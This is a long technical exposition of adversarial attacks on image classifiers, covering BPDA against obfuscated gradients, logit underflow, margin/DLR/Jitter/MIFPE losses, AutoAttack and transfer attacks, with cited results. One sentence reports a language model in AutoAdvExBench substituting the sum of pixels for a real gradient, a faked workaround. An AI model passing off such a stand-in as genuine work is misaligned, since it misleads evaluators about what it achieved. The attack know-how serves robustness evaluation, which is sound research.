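The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so it is a step function and its slope gives no guidance. Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by running their L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, they estimate how much each pixel's change contributed by multiplying the slope of f by the size of the change. They then return the pixel that contributed least to its original value and keep it fixed. They stop when the L2 attack fails. For random targets on MNIST, the method changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 and 56 for two versions of an earlier attack that adds pixels one by one.

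The L∞ distance has only kinks, but here they cause real trouble. Its slope is zero for every pixel except the one with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the distance term pulls back only the first, and f may push the second up to 0.51. Then the roles are reversed. A good L∞ attack changes many pixels by the same amount, so its solution lies where many kinks meet, and Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent did very poorly. They replaced the distance with

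Σ_i max(0, |δ_i| − τ)

which penalises every change above a threshold τ. (Their printed formula omits the absolute value.) The threshold starts at 1 and falls by a tenth each time all the changes fit below it. PGD with a fixed L∞ budget has no distance term, so the problem does not arise.

### Rounding to whole brightness levels

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If a value starts on a level and changes by less than half that distance, rounding restores the original. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves values by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely affects it. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack on ImageNet needed a mean L2 change of 0.32. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values in a picture, that is about a sixth of a level each, which rounding would erase.

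In practice the changes are uneven, and rounding weakens the attack only slightly. Carlini and Wagner ignore the discrete pixel levels during the search, round the result, and if necessary repair it by changing one value at a time, which never failed in their experiments.

### Preprocessing that hides the gradient

A defender can also put the rounding in front of the classifier, as in the second row of the one-pixel table. The gradient with respect to the pixel is then zero, so PGD returns the original picture. Robust accuracy looks almost as high as accuracy without an attack, although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that are missing or wrong for such reasons.

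Their remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let g be the preprocessing step and f the rest of the network. The attacker runs the real g to compute the output, and uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If g changes the picture only slightly, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, will often do:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

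In the one-pixel example, this replaces the slope of r(x) with 1, so the search climbs from 0.2 to 0.5, where the real classifier makes a mistake. Athalye and colleagues stress that the stand-in should be used only to calculate the gradient. When they also used it to compute the output, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, because they were attacking a different classifier.

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers' own attack left a CIFAR-10 classifier using this encoding with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% of a network with adversarial training alone. Using the identity function as the approximation in BPDA was enough to defeat JPEG compression and a reduction in the number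 of brightness levels.

Seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on unusable gradients, including random ones and ones that vanish in very deep calculations. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also list warning signs of such gradients, such as a one-step attack that beats PGD, or random guessing that finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Thermometer encoding had shown another of these signs, since adversarial examples made on a different network had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%.

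### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

The identity is still the standard stand-in. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses it for a defence that cleans pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that works in many small steps, because the full gradient takes too much time and memory. Using the identity can make the attack too weak. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked an ImageNet classifier behind several image compressors, using ten PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. The table gives the accuracy that remained with three sources of gradients, the last of which is a network trained to imitate the compressor.

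| Compressor | No attack | Compressor's own gradient | Identity | Trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG (smooth version for the gradient) | 70.30% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior is differentiable, but its gradient was no more useful than random noise. For HiFiC and CRDR, the real gradient was the best of the three, and using only the identity would have greatly overestimated their robustness. It is safer to try all three and keep the strongest attack. On a smaller sample, raising the number of steps from 10 to 400 cut CRDR's accuracy from 36.10% to 19.22%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic compression offers some real protection, though these figures suggest less than the ten-step test does.

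Spiking neural networks contain steps throughout, because their units either fire or do not. Researchers train them with a smooth stand-in for the step's derivative, and often attack them with the same one. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) notes that this can make a network look more robust than it is, and tries several stand-ins until an attack succeeds. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how gradients vanish with such stand-ins and proposes a more reliable test.

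Some evaluators check the gradient itself, and *DRIFT* (2025) does so by comparing it with the measured change in loss after a small step in a random direction. The mismatch was between about 0.001 and 0.01, which the paper takes as proof that the gradients are informative. But the median gradient had length 1.67. For a picture with 150,528 values, the usual size for this network, the slope in a random direction would typically be only about 0.004. If the mismatch is an absolute difference, it is about as large as the slopes it is meant to confirm.

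Attacks that need no gradient from the defended network provide a separate check, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends them for losses that are hard to differentiate. The Square attack, for example, tries random changes and uses only the classifier's output scores. *DIGN* (2026), a defence that combines noise with a filter, kept 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against Square and 75.8% against BPDA with the identity. The agreement is reassuring, but the BPDA attack used only 20 steps and no random start, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) shows why a second kind of attack matters. Training by reinforcement learning raised one network's accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%, but adversarial examples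 made on an ordinarily trained network still fooled it.

Finding a usable derivative is often the hardest part of an attack, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models could break published defences on their own. The best model, from early 2025, got 31 of 51 defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable and broke 11. In one failed attempt, a model wrapped the non-differentiable part in its own code and supplied the sum of the pixels as the gradient.

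## Saturated losses and the scale of the logits

The gradient of a differentiable network can still be too small for a computer to use. With cross-entropy, this happens wherever the loss is close to zero, because the slope with respect to the true logit has size 1 − p_y, which is never larger than the loss, −log p_y. An untargeted attack often starts in such a flat area because the network is confident in the true label, and a targeted attack ends in one because it lowers the cross-entropy to the target.

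### When a probability rounds to one

The input gradient of the untargeted loss can be regrouped as a sum over the rival classes:

∇ₓCE = Σ_{i ≠ y} p_i ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y)

When the network is confident, every p_i in this sum is tiny, so floating-point rounding can turn the slopes into zeros. PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the sign of each slope, so their small size would not matter in exact arithmetic.

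With two classes, the true class has probability p_y = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the gap between the true class's logit and the other class's. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, and adding 2⁻²⁴ or less to 1 gives 1. exp(−Δ) falls to 2⁻²⁴ when Δ is 24 · log 2, or about 16.6. So when the gap is about 17 or more, the computer stores p_y as exactly 1 and 1 − p_y as 0.

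The rival classes' probabilities stay nonzero at larger logit gaps than 1 − p_y does, because the floating-point format can store numbers much closer to 0 than to 1. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu calculate the gap Δ at which exp(−Δ) becomes zero. The table compares their thresholds with those for 1 − p_y.

| Number format | Gap at which 1 − p_y becomes 0 | Gap at which exp(−Δ) becomes 0 |
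|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.64 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.28 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.44 |

Between the two thresholds, the gradient is nonzero but can have the wrong sign. If the software computes the gradient with respect to the logits as p − y, the true class's entry is zero while the rival's remains nonzero. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 3 and the rival's at a rate of 1. Darkening the pixel would narrow the gap between the logits, so that is what the attacker should do. But with the true class's entry at zero, only the rival's rate of 1 affects the gradient, and the attack brightens the pixel.

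Beyond the second threshold, every slope is exactly zero and so is its sign. PGD then stays where it started.

### Same decisions, different gradients

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number multiplies the gap by that number but changes no decision, so the classifier has exactly the same adversarial examples. The next table shows the effect of this scaling on the two-pixel classifier at (0.6, 0.4), where the unscaled logits are (2, 1, 0).

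| Factor | Gap between cat and dog | 1 − p_cat, exact | 1 − p_cat in 32-bit | p_dog in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 200 | 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 | 0 |

With a factor of 200, the boundary still passes through (0.5, 0.5), but PGD on the cross-entropy cannot leave (0.6, 0.4). Anyone who measured robust accuracy with this attack would count the picture as robust.

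Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy with ε = 0.031, using 1,000 test images. For each factor they recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries equal to zero. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits, with no other change, gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

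In Croce and Hein's full comparison, the network classifies 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly. Every version of PGD they ran on the cross-entropy left accuracy at 78.94%, whatever the step size, while the margin loss brought it down to about 40%. Yu and Xu plot the gap between the two largest logits for the same network, which runs into the thousands. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 10 leaves 1,000, still far above the 32-bit threshold of 103, but dividing it by 1,000 leaves 10, which causes no underflow.

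Large logits can arise even when nobody intends to block attacks. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy on every one, so ordinary training favours larger logits. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found a case in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a US ballot paper. Their three convolutional networks had no defence, yet they kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change the image without limit. This accuracy cannot reflect real robustness, since an unlimited attacker could replace a blank bubble with a filled one. Mahmood and colleagues traced the attacks' failure to numerical instability, which made the software return gradients of zero. They knew of no earlier case in which an undefended network's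 gradients had disappeared.

### Leaving out the softmax

The simplest remedy is the margin loss. Its gradient is ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y), where i is the wrong class with the largest logit. This gradient is not multiplied by a probability, so it does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. When the two-pixel classifier's logits are scaled by 200, the gradient is 200 times (−5, 5), and PGD takes the same steps as it does with a factor of 1.

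The value of the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. This doesn't affect an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient, but it does affect a penalty method, where multiplying the logits by 200 has the same effect as multiplying the constant c by 200. Croce and Hein add that extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient of the margin loss as well. For example, if a defender divided ordinary logits by 10⁵⁰, 32-bit arithmetic would round them all to zero.

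### The difference of logits ratio

The DLR loss removes the dependence on scale by dividing the margin loss by z_π1 − z_π3, the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. A constant added to all the logits cancels in both differences, and a positive factor cancels in the ratio. The loss for the two-pixel picture is −1/2 whether the logits are (2, 1, 0) or (400, 200, 0). As long as the classifier predicts the correct label, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

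The division also changes the direction of the attack. Let a be the gap between the true logit and the strongest rival's, and b the gap between the true logit and the third-largest. The loss is then −a/b, and its slopes with respect to the three logits, from largest to smallest, are

−(b − a)/b², 1/b, −a/b²

The margin loss has slopes of −1, 1 and 0 with respect to the true logit, the strongest rival and the third logit. An attack that maximizes the DLR loss directs part of each step toward lowering the third logit, which does not bring the input any closer to the boundary with the strongest rival. With logits of (10, 1, 0.9), the DLR slopes are about −0.001, 0.110 and −0.109, so the attack mostly drives the two rivals apart and barely lowers the true logit. This may be why DLR did worse than the margin loss on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, leaving an accuracy of 44.50% instead of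 about 40%, though Croce and Hein do not test this explanation.

DLR uses the third-largest logit, which a two-class network does not have. Substituting the second-largest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified input, so the gradient would be zero. Mahmood and colleagues therefore modified DLR for their ballot classifiers and describe the result as an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's loss.

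For a targeted attack, Croce and Hein use

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

If the denominator were still z_π1 − z_π3, the loss would be constant at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this. The loss becomes positive when the target outscores the true class, even if another class outscores both.

### Small logits, and normalising with noise

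Logits can also be too small. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. Two of the networks had logits that were all close to zero, and their predicted probabilities never exceeded 0.51, while those of the other networks reached almost 1. Attacks using the cross-entropy loss overestimated the robustness of these two networks. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss changes too little from one attack step to the next.

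But a sign step ignores how much the loss changes, so the direction of the gradient is a more likely cause. Multiplying all the logits by c also changes the weights p_i in the gradient. When c is very large, nearly all the weight on the rivals goes to the strongest one, as in the margin loss. When c is very small, all rivals get almost the same weight, so the attack moves towards the average of nine wrong classes rather than towards the one within reach.

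Schwinn and colleagues' loss, Jitter, first brings the logits to a fixed range:

ẑ = softmax(α · z / ‖z‖∞)

Here ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the logits, and α is a constant that the attacker tunes. Dividing by ‖z‖∞ cancels any positive factor common to all the logits, but not a constant added to them. For example, (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5, 0), but adding 100 to each logit gives (102, 101, 100), which becomes about (1, 0.99, 0.98), with nearly equal entries.

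The attacker then maximises the distance between ẑ and the one-hot label Y, after adding random noise:

loss = ‖ẑ + noise − Y‖₂

Jitter adds noise because untargeted attacks tend to produce the same few mistakes, such as classifying cats as dogs. Each class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its entry in ẑ + noise − Y, so fresh noise at every step changes how much each rival class contributes and leads the search towards other wrong labels. Adding noise to the rivals' outputs would not have this effect with cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the true class. Once the attack has succeeded, Jitter divides the loss by the size of the change to the input, so that the search continues towards smaller changes.

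For one of the two networks with small logits, by Jin and Rinard, Schwinn and colleagues added the parts one at a time.

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy with normalised logits | 18.29% |
| Distance to the label with normalised logits | 18.13% |
| The same with noise | 7.54% |

Normalising accounted for most of the improvement, and replacing cross-entropy with a distance helped mainly because it made the noise usable. Jitter was stronger than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 networks. Its lead over the second-best loss was 13.8 percentage points on Jin and Rinard's network, but the median lead was about half a point.

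### Rescaling at every step

Yu and Xu keep the cross-entropy and choose a new scale for the logits at each step. Their loss, MIFPE (short for minimising the impact of floating-point errors), is

MIFPE = CE(T · z/Δ, y), where Δ = z_π1 − z_π2 and T = 1

The two largest logits are then always 1 apart, so multiplying all the logits by a common factor or adding the same constant to each has no effect. When computing the gradient, the attacker treats Δ as a fixed number. Otherwise a two-class network would have a scaled gap of 1 at every correctly classified input, and the gradient would be zero.

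To justify T = 1, Yu and Xu fixed the gap at various values and computed the relative rounding error of the gradient in a two-class example with 16-bit numbers. The error was smallest near T = 1, and a 100-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network was also strongest there. They conclude that rounding errors are a fundamental reason why attacks using the cross-entropy fail.

This explanation is clearly right for gaps above the underflow threshold, but one of their own tests is evidence against it below the threshold. They repeated the attack with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and found much the same pattern, except that the threshold moved. Because 64-bit numbers are about 500 million times finer, the variation should have almost disappeared if rounding had caused it. Changing T also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the rival classes, which could explain the variation because it does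 not depend on the number format. Testing a two-class network would distinguish the two explanations, because with a single rival the scale cannot affect the gradient's direction except through rounding.

The next table gives robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and Xu attacked, using attacks of 100 steps with momentum and shrinking step sizes. The last column gives each network's lowest accuracy on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, from a combination of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

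| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

On the first network, where underflow is the problem, MIFPE is no better than the margin loss. It gains more on the other networks. The network with hypersphere embedding has gaps below 1, too small to cause underflow, yet MIFPE lowers its accuracy by 7.58 points more than plain cross-entropy does. This also fits an explanation based on direction better than one based on rounding.

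Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replace the fixed T = 1 with a value that they recompute before each step. Before the attack succeeds, they maximise

c(1 − p_π1), where c = T/Δ and p_π1 is the top class's probability after scaling

This quantity multiplies the part of the gradient that closes the gap to the strongest rival. The larger it is, the less a rounding error of a given size matters. The best T satisfies

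T = Δ · B(B − 1)/(−S), where B = Σ_j exp(c(z_j − z_π1)) and S = Σ_j (z_j − z_π1) exp(c(z_j − z_π1))

B and S depend on T through c, so the attacker has to solve the equation numerically. For the two-pixel picture, the solution is about 1.14.

With two classes, the attacker maximises T/(1 + exp(T)), up to a constant factor. The maximum is 0.278, at T = 1.28. The original choice, T = 1, gives 0.269, which is within 4% of the maximum, so there was little to gain by changing it. The new loss, T-MIFPE, did not improve on MIFPE by as much as 0.2 percentage points on any network that Yu and colleagues tested, and it was slightly weaker on both ImageNet networks.

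Even with a good scale, an attack can miss adversarial examples that other attacks find. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called MMA, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy to 47.05%, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 39.76%.

### Comparing the losses on 43 networks

Croce and Hein used each of the three main losses to attack 43 published networks trained for L∞ robustness. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts. They ran both PGD, with several fixed step sizes, and their own Auto-PGD, which halves the step size when progress stalls. The table gives the average robust accuracy over the 43 networks.

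| Method | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowers the average by 4 to 5.5 points, while the better step-size rule lowers it by 1 or 2.

With Auto-PGD, three networks account for about three quarters of the average difference between cross-entropy and the margin loss. One is by Atzmon and colleagues, and another, by Pang and colleagues, kept an accuracy of 85.58% under cross-entropy but almost none under the margin loss. The third is an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from 23.83% under cross-entropy to zero under the margin loss. Over the other 40 networks, the margin loss is ahead by only about 1.2 points on average. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy was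 the strongest of the three losses.

DLR's lead over the margin loss also comes from a few networks. DLR was slightly weaker on most, but on one by Wang and Zhang, the best attack using DLR left an accuracy of 35.15%, against 56.71% for the margin loss. Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on any one network and never more than 5 points better. They prefer DLR for this reliability, which matters because an evaluator does not know beforehand whether a new defence is one of the few on which the margin loss does much worse.

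Under L2 budgets, the choice of loss made almost no difference in Croce and Hein's tests. With Auto-PGD, the three losses were within one point of each other on all six networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, they left robust accuracy at 69.60%, 70.06% and 70.20%, with cross-entropy slightly the strongest. Cross-entropy did not fail badly on any of the six, so the small differences may reflect the choice of networks rather than the norm. An L2 attack also needs a nonzero gradient, so underflow would stop it too.

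### AutoAttack

Since no loss is best on every network, Croce and Hein combined several attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to adjust. It consists of

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square, which needs no gradient

In AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 networks tested that had no random components. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8 of them.

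Some components succeed on networks where others fail. At worst, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack on the same network did, Square 70 and FAB 59. Targeted DLR was never as much as 12 points behind. Its largest gap was on a network whose output jumps as the input changes, which makes gradients of little use. Square reduced accuracy to 20.44% there and targeted DLR to 32.34%, while FAB had no effect.

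Cross-entropy is still worth including in the set because some defences add randomness. The same image can then get different labels on different runs, so an input just across the boundary may not stay misclassified. Raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the true label after the first error. On most of the randomised defences that Croce and Hein tested, cross-entropy was the strongest individual attack.

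Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it is still used that way. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version as the common test for CIFAR classifiers without randomness, with results reported on RobustBench. Their own defence starts from random internal states, so they use AutoAttack's version for randomised networks, which averages each gradient over 20 runs. They report a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. To check for unusable gradients, they also use black-box attacks and adversarial examples made on another network.

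### Attacks that must work on another network

In a targeted attack on the cross-entropy, the gradient is strong at first and fades after the attack succeeds. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that the gradient approaches zero once the network confidently outputs the target. Their threshold for confidence is a probability of 0.9, where the gradient is only ten times weaker than at the start, but it keeps shrinking as the probability rises. Taking the sign of the gradient does not help once its components are exactly zero.

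An attacker who only wants to fool this network can stop at that point. The flat area is a problem for an attacker who has to craft the example on a substitute network, because the target class's logit should then end up well ahead of the others, as with a large κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the logits of 50 images during such an attack on the ImageNet network ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead grew quickly to about 10 and then stopped growing, which they attribute to the vanishing gradient. But at a lead of 10, 32-bit arithmetic can still represent the rivals' probabilities accurately, and the attack uses only the sign of each slope, so small gradients alone should not stop it. Momentum may complete the explanation, because the large gradients from early steps can outweigh the small later ones and determine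 the sign.

An earlier proposal, by Zhao and colleagues, was to minimise the logit loss:

logit loss = −z_t

This is linear in the logits, so its slope never changes. Weng and colleagues tried three other changes:

- dividing all logits by a constant temperature T before computing the cross-entropy, so that the lead can grow T times as large before the loss flattens
- dividing them by the gap between the two largest logits, which keeps the target's probability below 0.73 and gives the same scaling as MIFPE with T = 1
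- replacing the cross-entropy with the angle between the last hidden layer's output and the target's weights

They used ResNet-50 to make targeted adversarial examples from 1,000 images, with an L∞ budget of 16 brightness levels, and tested them on DenseNet-121. The table gives the share of these examples that DenseNet-121 classified as the target class.

| Loss | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
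|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0% | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| Logit loss | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | 33.3% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by the gap | 33.3% | 65.8% | 76.5% |
| Angle | 38.9% | 72.5% | 77.2% |

Cross-entropy gained only 2.5 points from the last 200 steps, while the logit loss gained 7.8. Multiplying the logits by 2 instead of dividing them reduced the final success rate to 19.5%. Very large temperatures gave nearly the same results as the logit loss. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the weights in the gradient. As the temperature T grows, all classes get equal weight and the contributions of the other classes almost cancel out, so the gradient points in the direction that raises the target's logit.

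Equal weights are a disadvantage when an untargeted attacker is trying to cross the nearest boundary, but they seem to help a targeted attack transfer to another network. The attacker does not know which class will be the strongest rival on that network, so it makes sense to raise the target's logit relative to all of them.

The best loss depends on the substitute. With VGG-16 as the substitute, dividing by the gap succeeded against ResNet-50 in 12.0% of cases, the logit loss in 11.6%, a temperature of 5 in 6.9%, and the angle in 0.5%. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, no loss succeeded in more than 3.3% of cases against any other network. The choice of loss matters most for unlikely targets. When Weng and colleagues targeted the class that ResNet-50 ranked last of 1,000, cross-entropy succeeded in 7.0% of cases, the logit loss in 52.4%, and a temperature of 10 in 62.5%.

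They also crafted 100 images using four networks at once and sent them to Google's commercial image-recognition service. The service returned the chosen label for 16 of the images crafted with the logit loss and 15 of those crafted with a temperature of 5.

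## When a higher loss is not an adversarial example

An attack can fail even when every gradient is accurate and the search reaches the highest loss within the perturbation budget. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, but the predicted label also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If it is divided evenly, the true class can still be the predicted label even when its probability is low.

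### What a given loss guarantees

Suppose there are K classes. If the true class has a probability above 1/2, the other classes together have less than 1/2, so the classifier is right. If the true class has a probability below 1/K, the other K − 1 classes average more than 1/K, so at least one of them has a higher probability than the true class and the classifier is wrong.

If the probability of the true class is between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes, it does not determine by itself whether the classifier is right. For example, if there are ten classes and the true class has probability 0.3, the classifier is right when the other nine have about 0.08 each and wrong when one of them has 0.6. The table gives these thresholds as cross-entropy values.

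| Classes | Certainly right below | Certainly wrong above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 6.91 |

If the highest cross-entropy within the perturbation budget is below log 2, the budget contains no adversarial example. If it is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the input with the highest loss is adversarial. If it is between these thresholds, the model may still classify that input correctly even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the budget. This cannot happen with two classes, because the thresholds are equal.

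### Four classes and one input

The mismatch can occur even in a linear classifier with one input, δ, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Suppose the true class has a logit of 0, rival A has 2.1δ − 2, and rivals B and C each have −2δ − 2.1.

| δ | Logit of A | Logits of B and C | True-class probability | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.1 | −0.1 | 0.354 | 1.039 | −0.1 | true class |
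| −0.5 | −3.05 | −1.1 | 0.584 | 0.538 | −1.1 | true class |
| 0 | −2 | −2.1 | 0.725 | 0.322 | −2.0 | true class |
| 0.5 | −0.95 | −3.1 | 0.677 | 0.390 | −0.95 | true class |
| 1 | 0.1 | −4.1 | 0.468 | 0.760 | 0.1 | A |

The cross-entropy is highest at δ = −1, where B and C both score almost as high as the true class. The adversarial example is at δ = 1, where the cross-entropy is lower because only A has gained on the true class. At both points, the true class has a probability between 1/4 and 1/2.

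At δ = 0, the margin loss has slope 2.1, so an attacker who starts there and follows the slope moves right and succeeds. The cross-entropy has slope −0.15 at the same point, because B and C together outweigh A, so PGD on the cross-entropy moves left and fails.

From other starting points, the difference between the two losses is smaller. The cross-entropy has its minimum at δ = 0.13, so PGD climbs to the adversarial example from any point to the right of that, which is 43% of the interval. A perfect optimiser of the cross-entropy would go to δ = −1 and fail every time. PGD on the margin loss also ends at δ = −1 if it starts to the left of −0.02, so it succeeds from only 51% of the interval. However, the margin loss is highest at the adversarial example, and an attacker who runs one search per rival finds that maximum from every starting point.

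The mismatch also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all four by 3.5 moves the highest cross-entropy to δ = 1, because larger logits give the strongest rival more of the weight.

Because of this mismatch, maximising the cross-entropy perfectly can miss adversarial examples, but only those in which a rival class leads the true class by at most log(K − 1), which is 2.2 logits with ten classes. The cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(s)), where s is the smoothed margin, and s exceeds the margin loss by at most log(K − 1). On a correctly classified input, s is therefore at most log(K − 1). If some allowed input gives a rival a larger lead than that, its cross-entropy is higher than that of every correctly classified input.

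### An upper bound is the wrong thing to maximise

Robey and colleagues trace the mismatch to the way researchers chose the surrogate. Their argument has four steps:

1. The attacker wants to raise the 0-1 loss, and the defender wants to lower it.
2. The defender can replace the 0-1 loss with a smooth upper bound, because pushing an upper bound down forces the error down too.
3. The attacker gets no such guarantee by pushing the same bound up. The bound can rise while the 0-1 loss beneath it stays at zero.
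4. The two should therefore optimise different functions. The defender should minimise an upper bound, and the attacker should maximise a lower bound or the error itself.

The second step needs a small correction for cross-entropy, which is not an upper bound on the 0-1 loss when computed with natural logarithms. In the example, the classifier is wrong at δ = 1, so the 0-1 loss is 1, but the cross-entropy is only 0.760. Dividing the cross-entropy by log 2 makes it an upper bound without changing where its maximum occurs.

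To illustrate the third step, Robey and colleagues compare two outputs of a classifier. One gives the true class a probability slightly above 1/K and every rival 1/K or slightly less. The other gives the true class slightly less than 1/2 and a single rival slightly more. With ten classes and true-class probabilities of 0.11 and 0.49, the cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first output, which is correct, and 0.71 for the second, which is an error. They add that the loss of a correct output can be arbitrarily large, but this requires increasing the number of classes, because that loss never exceeds log K.

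The comparison leaves open whether one classifier would produce both outputs within the same budget. For that, Robey and colleagues construct a linear classifier with two inputs and the logits

true class: −x₂

rival B: −x₁

rival C: x₁

At (0, −1) the logits are 1 for the true class and 0 for each of its two rivals. The attacker has an L2 budget of 0.8. Raising x₂ lowers the true logit, while changing x₁ raises one rival's logit and lowers the other's. Within the budget, the cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.970 and the true class still leads by 0.2. A diagonal step of the same length to (0.57, −0.43) puts class C ahead of the true class by 0.13, although the cross-entropy there is only 0.920. PGD on the cross-entropy converges to (0, −0.2) from every start, because the loss has no other local maximum within the budget.

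The argument shows that the mismatch is possible, but not how often it occurs. Cross-entropy can still be useful to an attacker, because a loss above log K guarantees that the attack has succeeded.

### K − 1 problems, and what "exact" means

Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the error itself by solving the same K − 1 problems as for a linear classifier. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises z_j − z_y within the budget. For any network, the largest of these maxima is positive exactly when the budget contains an adversarial example.

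The Best Targeted Attack (BETA) searches for a separate change to the input for each wrong class and returns the one with the largest difference between the wrong class's score and the correct class's score. It closely resembles the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues but uses RMSprop, an optimiser similar to Adam.

The reformulation is exact only if the attacker finds the global maximum of every margin problem, and gradient ascent on a deep network may miss it. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by checking its label, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Gradient ascent can fail even when there is only one margin problem. With the two-class score |x| − 1 from the section on targeted attacks, it fails from 40% of the starting points.

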